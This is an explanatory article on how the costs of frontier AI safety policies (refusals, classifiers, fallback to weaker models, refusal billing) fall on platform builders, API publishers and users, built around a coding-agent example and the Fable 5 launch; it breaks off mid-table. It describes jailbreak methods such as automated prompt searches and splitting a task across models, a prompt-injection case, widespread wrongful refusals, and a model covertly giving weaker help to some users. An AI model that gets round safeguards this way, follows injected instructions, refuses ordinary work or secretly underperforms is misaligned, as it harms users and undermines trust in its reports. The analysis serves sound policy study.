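# Who pays for the safety policies of frontier AI models: costs and liability for platform builders, API publishers and users

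## The firms behind an AI agent and the costs of caution

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems on the market at a given time. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train these models and sell access to them, and many more firms build products on them. The companies that train the models also decide what the models will refuse to do. They may block requests that look like preparation for a cyberattack, or require a person to approve a payment. These safety policies aim to prevent harm, but they also cost money and time. Much of that cost, and much of the harm that the policies fail to prevent, falls on firms and people who had no part in writing them.

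AI agents make it harder to work out who pays. An agent is a system that carries out a task in many steps, operating other software along the way, and it usually depends on several companies.

### The parties

In this example, a firm of five people sells a coding agent to online shops. The firm and its customer are invented, but the companies they depend on are real. The agent uses Anthropic's model, Claude, which the firm buys through Amazon Bedrock, a service from Amazon's cloud company, AWS, that sells access to models from many developers. The owner of one customer, a bicycle parts shop, has noticed that some buyers received the same refund twice. She asks the agent to find and fix the fault in the shop's code, check that nobody could forge a refund request, and then pay one refund that the shop still owes. To pay the refund, the agent has to reach Stripe, which processes the shop's card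 payments. Stripe runs a server through which agents can read a shop's payment records and, within limits, change them. Stripe's guide, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, is named after the open standard that connects agents to outside tools.

Anthropic is the provider in this chain, a company that trains a frontier model and sells access to it. AWS is the cloud reseller. It offers models trained by other companies and adds its own terms and abuse monitoring. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* explains that the charge appears on the AWS bill. The five-person firm is the platform builder, a firm that builds a product or an agent on a provider's model and serves its own customers. Stripe is the API publisher, a term that covers any firm whose interface, tool server or website AI agents call. An API, or application programming interface, lets one program send requests to another. The bicycle shop is the end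 user. An outsider is a person or firm that is harmed by the use of a model and has no contract with anyone in the chain. If a thief also subscribed to the coding agent and got it to write a program that copies card numbers from an unrelated shop's checkout, the cardholders would be outsiders.

This arrangement is ordinary. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) describes a similar one for a customer service chatbot, in which one organisation supplies the model, another hosts it, and a client developer adds guardrails and specialist knowledge. Some companies fill two roles, such as OpenAI, which is both provider and platform builder because it runs its ChatGPT Agent on its own model.

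Legal writers divide the chain similarly but use different names, which can mislead. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) call the main roles developer, deployer, user and recipient. A recipient experiences an AI system's action but had no part in producing it. The EU's AI Act distinguishes model providers, system providers and deployers, as Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt explain in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026). The five-person firm is therefore a "deployer" for Reed and colleagues but a "system provider" under the Act, where the "deployer" would be the bicycle shop.

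Nobody in the chain sees all of it. Reed and colleagues point out that developers know the weaknesses of their models but not how customers will use them. The firms that adapt a model are often smaller and less expert, although harm occurs in the settings they adapt it for. Users understand their own business best, but may never learn of a fault that somebody further up the chain has already found. Some parties have no dealings with each other; Stripe's customer, for example, is the shop, not Anthropic. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) note in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* that website owners may have no relationship with the developer of an agent that visits their sites, and no way to negotiate terms.

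The platform builder has a contract with its model provider but few alternatives. Nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues catalogued run on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. Switching between them can be expensive because, as *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) argues, developers build their applications around the peculiarities of one model. Some business platforms reduce this problem by letting customers choose among several providers. A small firm can still leave a provider it finds too strict, but it may have to rebuild part of its product.

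### The forms that caution takes

A refusal occurs when the model itself, or a separate safety system, declines a request. It is the most familiar form of caution, and it shades into milder and harsher ones. The bicycle shop's agent could run into any of the following:

- The model declines. Its training has taught it to turn down certain kinds of request, and it replies that it will not help.
- A safety classifier blocks the request. This is a smaller AI system that checks requests and outputs, and it can stop an answer before it begins or halfway through.
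- The request goes to a weaker model. The usual name for this is fallback; the shop gets its answer, but usually from a less capable model.
- The agent stops to ask for confirmation. It prepares the refund and waits for the owner to approve it.
- The provider or the reseller restricts an account. A run of suspicious requests can slow, limit or end a customer's access.

Several companies influence how cautious an AI agent is. AWS's *This content has been blocked by our content filters on Amazon Bedrock*, a guide for public-sector customers, traces refusals to each model provider's training and acceptable-use rules, and to AWS's own protections against abuse. The API publisher can add its own checks. Stripe, for example, marks creating a refund as needing human confirmation, but not reading refund records.

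Whoever sets a safety rule usually relies on others to carry it out. In Computer Use, for example, a tool that lets a model operate a browser or a phone, Google's safety system classes each action the model proposes as allowed, blocked or in need of confirmation. Payments are among the categories it covers. When an action needs confirmation, the platform builder has to write the code that requests it from the end user, who then has to respond. Builders can switch off some of these checks, but Google warns that they may still receive a request for confirmation.

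Blocked requests also make work for builders. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, when a classifier refuses a request, the builder receives a successful response labelled as a refusal, so software that checks only for errors will miss it. If the builder has written no code to handle that label, the customer may get an empty reply. Builders can have another Claude model retry the request automatically, but they have to set this up themselves, and Anthropic recommends no substitute for some categories. On its *Claude Fable 5.1* page, for a model launched in September 2026, the reseller AWS tells customers that refusal rates are "materially higher" than on earlier Claude models and that they should treat a refusal as a "primary response path", meaning a normal outcome that their software must handle.

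Caution can also delay answers. OpenAI holds back some answers on cybersecurity and biology while it runs additional checks, and may offer the user a faster, less capable model instead. Some refusals have little to do with protecting the public. For example, Anthropic's classifiers block help with developing competing AI models, which the company's commercial terms restrict.

### Wrongful refusals and missed harms

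The shop's owner is doing sensible maintenance when she asks whether anyone could forge a refund, but a thief might type almost the same sentence. AWS concedes that safety mechanisms "can't distinguish between malicious intent and legitimate business need", and cites police analysts who review threats and health workers who process crisis intervention notes. Anthropic likewise warns that harmless security work can trigger its cybersecurity classifier.

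Any such system therefore makes two kinds of error. It can block a harmless request (a wrongful refusal, or false positive) or let a harmful one through (a missed harm, or false negative). If a provider makes a given classifier stricter, it will miss fewer harms but wrongly refuse more requests. To reduce both errors, it needs a better classifier or better information about who is asking.

Wrongful refusals and missed harm tend to hurt different people. Wrongful refusals mostly hurt the parties inside the chain. The shop waits for its repair, and the platform builder deals with the complaint and perhaps loses a subscription. The provider may hardly notice unless many builders leave. Missed harm tends to hurt people outside the chain. If the thief's request gets through, the builder and the provider have served a paying customer, and the loss falls on cardholders who have never heard of either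 company.

A missed harm sometimes falls on the end user, as when instructions hidden in a web page trick an agent into sending the shop's money to a stranger. People outside the chain can also be hurt by a wrongful refusal. If the block stops the owner from finding a security hole, the provider's caution harms anyone a thief later robs through that hole.

### Why the party that sets the policy may not feel its effects

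Helbling's *What Are Externalities?* (2010), an introduction written for the International Monetary Fund, describes externalities as the effects of economic decisions on people not directly involved in the transaction. An external cost is a harmful externality, a cost that a decision imposes on people other than the one who makes it. The cardholders are a clear case. The platform builder is a less obvious one because it is a paying customer downstream of the provider. But it has no say in how strict the classifier should be and has to live with the result, so the idea applies to it as well.

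When a provider decides how much to block, it weighs the consequences for itself, such as lost sales, complaints, damage to its reputation and the risk of a lawsuit. It isn't billed for the day the bicycle shop lost or for the stolen card numbers. It may not know about either, since a classifier evaluates the request without measuring what the job is worth to the customer.

The provider bears some of these costs itself. Builders can complain, ask for an exemption or move to a competitor, so wrongful refusals can reduce the provider's revenue. Outsiders have no contract to cancel, so their losses affect the provider only if a court, a regulator or the press connects the harm to the model. That connection may be hard to establish when, for example, a stolen card number has passed between several people.

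There is some evidence that harm to outsiders has little effect on the companies involved. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) matched public records of AI incidents to the risk warnings that companies must give investors in US securities filings, and checked whether the company involved had warned of that type of harm. The filings usually covered system failures, which harm the company directly, but almost never covered damage to society at large, such as to the supply of reliable information or to democratic processes. Allmendinger and colleagues attribute the gap to the lack of a single victim who can hold the company to account when a harm falls on everyone. This evidence is indirect, because a filing shows what a company tells its investors and not what it spends on safeguards. Still, when a company decides what to block, it probably gives little weight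 to harms that it does not regard as financial risks.

In Tsoy's economic model (*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, 2026), the firms that buy access to an AI model bear all the costs of accidents. Even so, the provider may invest too little in safety because it recovers only part of the benefit through its fees.

### Four kinds of cost

"Cost" has so far covered several different things, which reach the parties by different routes.

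| Kind of cost | What it covers | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Money billed | Charges for requests that a safeguard stopped, and for retries on another model | The coding firm pays for half an answer that a classifier cut off, then pays for the retry |
| Work lost | Delay, unfinished tasks and poorer results | The refund fault stays in the shop's code for another day |
| Access lost | Limits, suspensions and bans | AWS suspends the coding firm because of the thief's requests, and the bicycle shop loses its agent |
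| Legal exposure | Claims for damages, fines and duties under a contract | The coding firm has to answer to AWS for what the thief typed |

A single refusal can cause any one of these without the others. Anthropic charges for some refusals but not for a cybersecurity refusal that comes before any output, so the owner's blocked security check might delay her by a day without adding to anyone's bill. People can also lose access when nobody objected to their own requests. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warns that the company may temporarily cut off a whole organisation over suspicious traffic if the organisation does not supply a separate code for each end user.

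Legal exposure comes mainly from harm that goes undetected, and a contract can assign it to someone other than the party best able to prevent that harm. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* makes customers responsible for what both they and their end users put into a model. Gardhouse and colleagues note that American software companies have sometimes similarly pushed risk management on to end users, and they warn that this can undermine safety when the people responsible lack practical control.

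## How a provider decides how much to block

A safety classifier can only estimate how likely a request is to be harmful, and the provider chooses how high the estimate may go before the classifier blocks the request. When the owner of the bicycle shop asks whether anyone could forge a refund, there is a small chance that she is a thief. The provider should weigh that chance and the losses that would follow from refusing an honest owner or helping a thief. In practice, its decision depends on how much of each loss the provider itself would bear.

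### The blocking threshold

Let p be the probability that a request is harmful. If the provider lets a harmful request through, somebody suffers harm valued at H. If it blocks a harmless request, somebody loses B, which covers the delay, the unfinished work and the complaint. Assume for now that correct decisions cause no losses.

Letting the request through then has an expected cost of p × H. Blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × B, because a block does damage only when the request was harmless. For everyone together, blocking is the better choice when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × B, which rearranges to:

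p > B / (B + H)

Suppose a wrongful refusal costs $5 and a missed harm costs $10,000. The joint threshold is then 5/10,005, or about 0.05%. At that level, there are 2,000 harmless requests for every harmful one. Blocking all 2,001 costs $10,000 in wrongful refusals (2,000 × $5), the same as the cost of the one harm it prevents.

The provider feels only part of these costs. Let b be the share of B that reaches it, and h the share of H. A provider that considers only its own costs blocks when:

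p > bB / (bB + hH)

This threshold is lower than the joint one when b is smaller than h, so the provider blocks too much, and higher when b is larger, so the provider blocks too little. The shares affect the threshold only through their ratio. A provider that bears a tenth of each cost therefore sets the same threshold as one that bears all of both, although it has less reason to pay for a better classifier.

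| Whose costs count | b | h | Blocks above | Harmless requests per harmful one at that level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | 1 | 1 | about 0.05% | 2,000 |
| The provider's, when victims can rarely trace the harm to it | 0.2 | 0.05 | about 0.2% | 500 |
| The provider's, when it has to answer for the whole harm | 0.2 | 1 | about 0.01% | 10,000 |

If a request has a 0.1% chance of being harmful, and letting it through costs $10 on average while blocking it costs about $5, everyone together would be better off with a block. But a provider that bears a twentieth of the cost of the harm expects to lose 50 cents by letting the request through and a dollar by blocking it, so it lets the request through. A provider that bears the whole cost makes the opposite mistake when the chance of harm is 0.02%. It blocks the request because that saves it a dollar on average, but everyone together ends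 up about $3 worse off.

### What the formula leaves out

These amounts and shares are illustrative. Outsiders cannot observe b and h, and a provider may not know them either. The formula also uses a single number for H, which should include only the harm that an answer adds. If the thief could get the same help from another model, a refusal prevents very little harm, so the case for blocking is weaker.

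At the other extreme, H can be so large that the formula stops being useful. If a missed harm cost $1 billion instead of $10,000, the joint threshold would fall to about one in 200 million. No classifier can estimate probabilities that precisely, so a provider that accepts such a figure would have to block nearly everything on the topic.

A provider can justify blocking more requests if it sends them to a weaker model instead of refusing them, because a customer who gets a weaker model's answer loses less than one who gets nothing. Attackers complicate the decision further because they can rephrase a blocked request or split it into parts that each look harmless.

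The number of harmless requests a provider blocks depends on the quality of its classifier as well as on the threshold. A better classifier gives most harmless requests a lower risk estimate, so fewer of them exceed the same threshold. If a provider announces that it now blocks half as much, that figure alone doesn't show whether the provider became more lenient or its classifier became more accurate.

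Finally, a provider may have motives that the formula omits. Its staff may care about strangers whom no court will compensate, which has the same effect as a higher h. The provider may also gain from refusing some requests, such as those from a competitor.

### The safety margin

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to block some requests it knows are probably harmless. Anthropic calls these requests the safety margin. A wide margin makes the classifier more likely to catch every harmful request. It also limits the damage from jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get round its safeguards. A minor jailbreak usually gives access only to requests inside the margin, not to the dangerous ones beyond it.

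In a later post, Anthropic sorted cybersecurity requests into four categories. Two of them are "dual use", meaning the same work can help both attackers and defenders.

| Category | Examples | What Anthropic intended for Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a system's defences by breaking in, writing code that exploits a weakness | Block it until there are better ways to limit access to trustworthy users |
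| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding weaknesses that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as part of the margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, installing security updates | Allow it, and accept some blocks in error |

The bicycle shop's job falls into more than one of these categories. Fixing the double refund is debugging. Checking whether anyone could forge a refund request means looking for a weakness, which probably counts as low-risk dual use. The owner thinks of the job as one task, but the margin may stop the agent halfway through.

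The company can widen or narrow the margin. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic made it "much larger than in any prior launch". Over the following five months, the threshold moved several times for different reasons, which allows a partial test of the formula.

### The launch of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5 but has stronger safeguards. Only a small group of trusted partners could use Mythos 5, which, according to the company, can find and exploit software weaknesses better than all but the most skilled human experts. This capability raised H in the formula, which implies a stricter threshold.

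Timing mattered too. In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, a long document on the model's safety and abilities, Anthropic wrote that it had put the robustness and coverage of its classifiers first so that it could launch sooner, and would improve their precision later. Anthropic could therefore release a strict Fable 5, release a lenient one, or hold the model back. Compared with holding it back, a user whose request went to an older model lost nothing. The option of holding the model back, which the formula leaves out, makes a wide margin look better than it would if a more precise classifier had been ready.

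Anthropic wrote in its launch post that the safeguards would trigger, on average, in less than 5% of sessions. That figure includes justified blocks, and it does not give the share of requests or users affected. The rate also varies widely between users. A novelist might never trigger the safeguards, but a biologist would trigger them constantly, because Anthropic had routed most biology and chemistry requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8.

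The margin gave those users poorer answers. Platform builders had the extra work of setting up the fallback that Anthropic's own apps provided automatically. The company also began to keep all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, including traffic that came through resellers. This is a burden for any builder that has promised its customers not to store their data. Anthropic expected the records to help it detect new attacks and reduce false positives.

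Anthropic bore some of the cost itself. In the month before the launch, it doubled the number of people working on the cybersecurity safeguards by moving staff from other teams. Some evidence suggested that the effort had worked. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, and found none, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test.

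Complaints began at once. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade the day after launch. The question soon received a normal answer. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that even Andrej Karpathy, a well-known researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

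Around the launch, Anthropic's head of product management, Dianne Na Penn, told Fortune (2026), "We recognize that there might be some benign requests that end up being blocked." The company had decided that its users would have to put up with these blocks for a while.

A provider that felt little of the harm to outsiders would not have launched Fable 5 this way. The securities filings that Allmendinger and colleagues examined suggest that technology companies seldom treat harm to society as a financial risk, which points to a low h. But Understanding AI judged Fable 5's filters almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model. A large cyberattack or a biological weapon may be an exception, because the public and the government would probably connect it to the model. Anthropic may also simply care about such harm. The launch is consistent with both explanations, so the formula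 cannot be used to distinguish them.

### The undisclosed limits

Most of the new safeguards were visible to users, but one was hidden. In the original system card, Anthropic disclosed that Fable 5 would deliberately give less effective help with "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced language models, such as building the infrastructure to train them. Users would not be told or switched to another model. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), an essay published the next day, reproduces the passage. Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

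Anthropic said it feared that its model would speed up the work of other developers, who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. It added that technical limits would also apply to people who ignored its ban on using Claude to build competing models. But such a refusal protects Anthropic's business as well as the public. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic was still allowing itself to use its best model for frontier research. A provider that loses business when it helps a competitor has a reason to refuse even if nobody else is harmed. In the formula, this is like an h above 1, and it makes the provider stricter than everyone together would want.

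The limits directly affected AI developers and researchers, who might get a worse answer without knowing it. They also indirectly affected many more people than the 0.03% figure suggests. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* describes safety researchers who hesitated to use the model at all because they could not tell whether the limits covered their projects.

Secrecy also affects b, the provider's share of the cost of wrongful refusals. Users who never learn of a block cannot complain about it, so the provider is under less pressure and loses the information it needs to correct the mistake. According to the essay, complaints about visible blocks made Anthropic's earlier classifiers more accurate. The essay also includes an argument for hiding safeguards. Some automated jailbreaks work by trying thousands of prompts and noting which ones the classifier blocks, and a hidden safeguard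 deprives them of that signal. But according to the essay, this would also be a reason to hide the cybersecurity safeguards, which Anthropic had not done.

The company quickly reversed its policy. Late on June 10, according to Understanding AI, it announced that it would openly send such requests to Opus 4.8, and it revised the system card on June 11. "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize for not getting the balance right", a spokesperson told Goldman, warning that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers. One commenter on the essay soon had an apparent false positive when Fable 5 handed over to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. The commenter thought the answer was good and would not have noticed the switch without the notification.

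Public anger made Anthropic change course by turning a hidden burden on customers into a visible problem for the company. Anthropic announced no new evidence about the harm such requests might do. The complaints came from prominent researchers and a former White House adviser, and a small platform builder with the same complaint would have had far less influence.

### The suspension and the return

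On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With their method, the model identified several software weaknesses and produced code showing how to exploit one of them.

The order barred foreign nationals, wherever they were, from using either model, including Anthropic's own non-citizen staff, according to Tom's Hardware. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

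For 19 days, no request to Fable 5 got through, however harmless. American customers lost access even though the order was not aimed at them. Platform builders that had already moved their products to Fable 5 had to move them back, and their contracts determined whether they could claim compensation for the disruption. Mythos 5's users included organisations that defend critical software, so people who depend on that software may have had less protection while those organisations were without the model. A set of US organisations regained Mythos 5 after the government approved this on June 26, but Anthropic was still negotiating access for others when the controls ended on June 30.

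Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on July 1. Customers of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft waited longer, so a firm like the five-person coding company, which buys Claude through AWS, would have been among the last to get it back.

The model became available again with a new classifier, which Anthropic had trained to block the reported technique. Anthropic found that the classifier blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases, but acknowledged that it also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Most of the programmers affected had no interest in security research.

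By Anthropic's own account, this stricter setting prevented very little harm. In its tests, several less capable models could find the same weaknesses, and every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. The technique unlocked only requests within the safety margin, and these were for routine defence. If that is right, the harm Fable 5 added, H, was close to zero. The joint threshold then approaches 100%, so blocking these requests justified almost no cost to programmers.

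For Anthropic, however, the penalty for letting them through had become enormous. One borderline failure had led to the loss of its best model worldwide. That penalty bore no relation to the harm done, but it had the same effect as a very high h. As the formula predicts for a provider in that position, Anthropic adopted a stricter classifier and most of the cost fell on its customers.

This reading relies heavily on Anthropic's account, which does not include the government's reasoning. Anthropic had a strong incentive to present the bypass as minor, though researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce, tested the old and new safeguards and, according to the company, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. There is also a case for blocking a harmless breach, because attackers might improve a method that reaches into the margin today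 and use it for something worse.

### The biology update

Biology had the widest margin. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published on August 7, confirmed that the company had intentionally launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. It gave two reasons: misuse could be catastrophic, and harmless research can look very much like dangerous research. Scientists who make a live vaccine, for example, have to grow the pathogen it protects against. This is the situation in which H is too large for fine distinctions. Anthropic estimated that a more precise classifier would have delayed the launch by weeks or months.

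For about two months, much of the burden of blocking fell on people with ordinary questions, including patients trying to understand their lab results, students, and doctors and nurses who wanted help with clinical work. Everyone who used Fable 5 for something else benefited because they got the model earlier.

The August update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's testing. The company rewrote the rules the classifier learns from, describing harmless uses in much more detail, and asked internal and external experts to comment. It then generated new training data from the rules, retrained the classifier and checked that the classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research.

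Anthropic had extended the block to more requests in July, but in August it was able to narrow the margin because the classifier had become better at distinguishing questions about symptoms from questions about virology. Users gained, and if the company's checks were sound, outsiders lost little or nothing.

Professional biologists gained much less. Fable 5 still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The company proposed trusted access programmes for these users, with fewer refusals for vetted customers. Such a programme changes p rather than the threshold, because a question about toxins is less worrying when the provider knows that a pharmaceutical laboratory sent it.

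### Later models

Anthropic relaxed one part of its cybersecurity policy with its next models. According to the company, Opus 5 had the same safeguards as Fable 5, except that any user could now ask it to look for weaknesses in source code, the form in which programmers write software. Anthropic still blocked searches for weaknesses in compiled programs, the form in which software runs, because attackers often have no access to the source code. The bicycle shop's owner has her own source code, so she would benefit directly from this change.

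Fable 5.1 followed on September 1 with the same exception. Anthropic wrote in the model's *System Card* (2026) that it had chosen a wider safety margin because the model was better at hacking. It seems to have meant wider than Opus 5's, since it expected Fable 5.1's safeguards to trigger more often than Opus 5's but to produce significantly fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch. To check the effect on harmless work, Anthropic took cybersecurity-related traffic from two older models and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked far fewer of these sessions than Fable 5's did.

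The tests of Fable 5.1 give little sign that reducing wrongful refusals weakened its protection. An automated attacker had about as much difficulty with it as with Fable 5. Testers from Trajectory Labs, a firm that Anthropic hired, spent roughly 74 hours on it and never obtained a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, they obtained one by splitting the task into parts that the safeguards allow and having a less capable second model supply the critical steps. A threshold applied to each request separately cannot easily prevent this, because each part may have a very low p, and a threshold low enough to catch the parts would also block a great deal of ordinary programming.

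Customers' complaints probably contributed to the change. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) describes the September release as a possible new pattern, in which a company must respond to its customers' concerns as well as offer a more intelligent model. If so, b is well above zero, at least for customers who can switch providers. However, AWS's warning to its customers about Fable 5.1's refusals indicates that the relief was only partial.

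The largest reduction in blocks since the biology update came with Fable 5.2 in November. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks in early testing than with Fable 5.1. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. The company maintains that the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, blocks fell because the classifier improved, not because Anthropic tolerated more harm.

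The block counts cannot confirm this. They include both justified and wrongful refusals, so they would also fall if a classifier started to miss harmful requests. They also come from Anthropic's own chat, coding and office apps, and platform builders that use the API may see different refusal rates. A firm whose customers mostly ask for security checks will see far more refusals than the average user of a chat app.

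Penetration testers, who break into systems with their owners' permission, and most professional biologists still run into Fable 5.2's safeguards. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic has recently expanded the verification programmes through which organisations in these fields can apply for Mythos 5.2. Those that do not apply or do not qualify get answers from Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology.

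## What a blocked request costs the developer

Suppose a bicycle shop's owner uses an agent that a five-person firm runs on Fable 5.2. The agent has already read the shop's code and now sends the model a request to check whether anyone could forge a refund request. If Fable 5.2 refuses, the owner gets an answer from Opus 4.8 only if the firm has written software that detects the refusal and retries the request on that model.

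### From refusal to retry

A refusal arrives with the HTTP status code 200, which means success. The response's "stop_reason" field, which records why the model stopped writing, is set to "refusal".

The response also names the policy area, such as "cyber" or "bio", and gives a short explanation. Anthropic advises builders to show the explanation to people but not have software interpret it, because the wording can change. Both fields are empty when a refusal fits no named category, so builders' code must also handle these cases.

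A request may be blocked even if the shop's owner typed nothing suspicious. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, web search results and material from connected services. If an agent opens a log of past attacks on the shop during a harmless repair, the log could trigger a refusal.

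Once the firm's code detects the refusal, it should send the request to a different model, because Fable 5.2 would probably refuse again while the blocked content is still in the conversation. If the refusal came partway through an answer, the code also has to treat the text it received as incomplete.

Setting a fallback is simple for one request, but an agent sends requests from many places. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, warn that the code for retry buttons, regenerated messages and follow-ups to tool calls often builds its own requests and can omit the fallback setting. Subagents, the helpers that a main agent starts for parts of a job, also need the setting. A firm that records the model it requested instead of the one that answered will also credit Fable with work that Opus did.

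To catch such gaps, Anthropic recommends counting refusals and successful fallbacks separately and raising an alarm when the two numbers diverge. Developers of shared tools have had to adapt too. Willison (2026) announced in *llm-anthropic 0.28* that when Claude refuses a request, his software for using the model now raises a special exception, a signal that interrupts the program.

### Which refusals Anthropic charges for

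Anthropic charges by the token, a piece of text about four characters long in English. It charges for some refusals that arrive before any output but not others, depending on the category.

| Category | What it covers | Harmless work that can trigger it | Charge before any output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Malware, code that exploits weaknesses | Defensive security work | None |
| Biology | Dangerous laboratory methods | Useful life sciences research | Normal input price |
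| Frontier model development | Help with building competing AI models | Ordinary machine-learning work | Normal input price |
| Reasoning extraction | Attempts to make the model write out its internal reasoning | Prompts that ask for reasoning in a set format | Normal input price |
| General harms | Other areas of the usage policy | Various | None |

Refusals without a category are also free if they come before any output. If a classifier stops an answer midway, the builder pays for the input and the output so far, whatever the category.

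On June 2, 2026, Anthropic stopped charging API customers for refusals that came before any output, according to its *Claude Platform* (2026). On September 24, Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) announced that the company was resuming charges for such refusals in the categories of biology, frontier model development and reasoning extraction on all platforms, including those of resellers.

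Anthropic says it charges for these refusals to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. Free refusals make it cheap to search for a jailbreak by trial and error. The company says it chose these three categories because it measures few false positives in them, so honest customers should rarely have to pay. It also says it may change the list as it continues to measure.

That reasoning holds better for the average customer than for a builder that serves biologists. A category can produce few false positives across all of Anthropic's traffic and still produce many for one firm. In the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic describes false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block". By that definition, refusing a harmless virology question that falls within the safety margin is not a false positive, because Anthropic intends to block it. If the billing rule uses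 the same definition, the builder pays for that refusal.

Anthropic bears the computing cost of cybersecurity refusals that come before any output, which gives it a small financial reason to make its cybersecurity classifier more precise. It lacks this incentive in the categories where refusals are billed, and has to rely on complaints, lost sales and its own tests instead.

A builder can also incur charges by accident, by telling a model to reason in a scratchpad before it answers or to fill in a data field called "reasoning". Anthropic's classifier may treat this as an attempt to extract the model's thinking, which someone could use to train a copy. If the instruction is in the system prompt, which is sent with every request, the builder could pay for repeated refusals. Anthropic recommends no fallback model for this category, so the builder has to reword the prompt.

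### The prompt cache and the fallback credit

An agent normally sends the whole conversation with every request, including any files it has already read. To avoid reprocessing it, builders use a prompt cache, which stores the processed text. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, storing text for five minutes costs 1.25 times the normal input price. Reading it back usually costs a tenth of the normal input price, and less on some newer models.

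Each model has its own cache, so when Fable 5.2 refuses a request and the firm turns to Opus 4.8, the firm has to store the entire conversation again. For a long conversation, this can cost far more than the refusal.

Anthropic offers a fallback credit to cover the extra cost of retrying a refused request on another model. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* explains that the refusal comes with a code, which the builder sends back with the retry. Anthropic then bills the retry as though the whole conversation had been on the new model.

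There are three ways to arrange the retry:

- The API retries the request itself. The builder can let Anthropic choose the substitute or name up to three models, and Anthropic applies the credit automatically.
- Anthropic's software kit retries from the builder's side. It also applies the credit automatically.
- The builder writes its own retry and has to claim the credit.

The five-person firm buys Claude through Amazon Bedrock, which does not offer the API's automatic retry. The firm can still use the software kit, which works on every platform.

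A builder that claims the credit itself must do so within five minutes of the refusal. The retry must repeat the original instructions, messages and tool definitions exactly and go to a substitute model that Anthropic permits. AWS's *Fallback credit for refused requests (beta)*, written for Fable 5, adds that a customer can use each code only once and gets no code if the refused request read nothing from the cache. If the firm asks the shop's owner before switching to a weaker model and she takes more than five minutes to reply, the credit expires.

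Builders never receive a credit for refusals by Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's cheapest model, or for refusals in batches, which let them submit many requests at once for half the normal price. The API also cannot retry refused batch requests automatically, so the builder has to find them and submit them again.

When Anthropic's servers have run a tool, such as a web search, before the refusal, the builder can use the credit only by having the new model continue the unfinished answer. This keeps Anthropic from running the tool again and charging for it twice. The new model can't continue the answer if the builder required a fixed format or forced the model to use a tool. In that case the builder loses the credit and pays for the tool again.

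After a refusal triggers the automatic retry, Anthropic's API sends later turns of the same conversation straight to the substitute model for about an hour. This spares the builder repeated refusals, but the weaker model then handles harmless work too. If the shop's agent starts with the forgery check, Opus 4.8 may also repair the double refund. The firm could avoid this by giving the forgery check to a subagent, because only the agent that receives the refusal switches models.

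### A worked example

Suppose the conversation with the shop's agent has reached 150,000 tokens, all of them in Fable 5.2's cache. The firm pays these prices per million tokens:

| Model | Storing in the cache | Reading from the cache | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | $10.00 | $0.20 | $40 |
| Opus 4.8 or Opus 5 | $6.25 | $0.50 | $25 |

The Opus 4.8 prices come from Anthropic's published rate card. Opus 5 costs the same, so retrying a request blocked for biology costs no more than retrying one blocked for cybersecurity.

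Reading the 150,000-token conversation on Fable 5.2 costs 3 cents, at $0.20 per million tokens. Storing it again for Opus costs about 94 cents, but with the credit, reading it there costs 7.5 cents. The 2,000 tokens that Fable 5.2 writes before a mid-stream refusal cost 8 cents.

| When the refusal arrives | Charge for the refused attempt | Total without the credit | Total with the credit |
|---|---|---|---|
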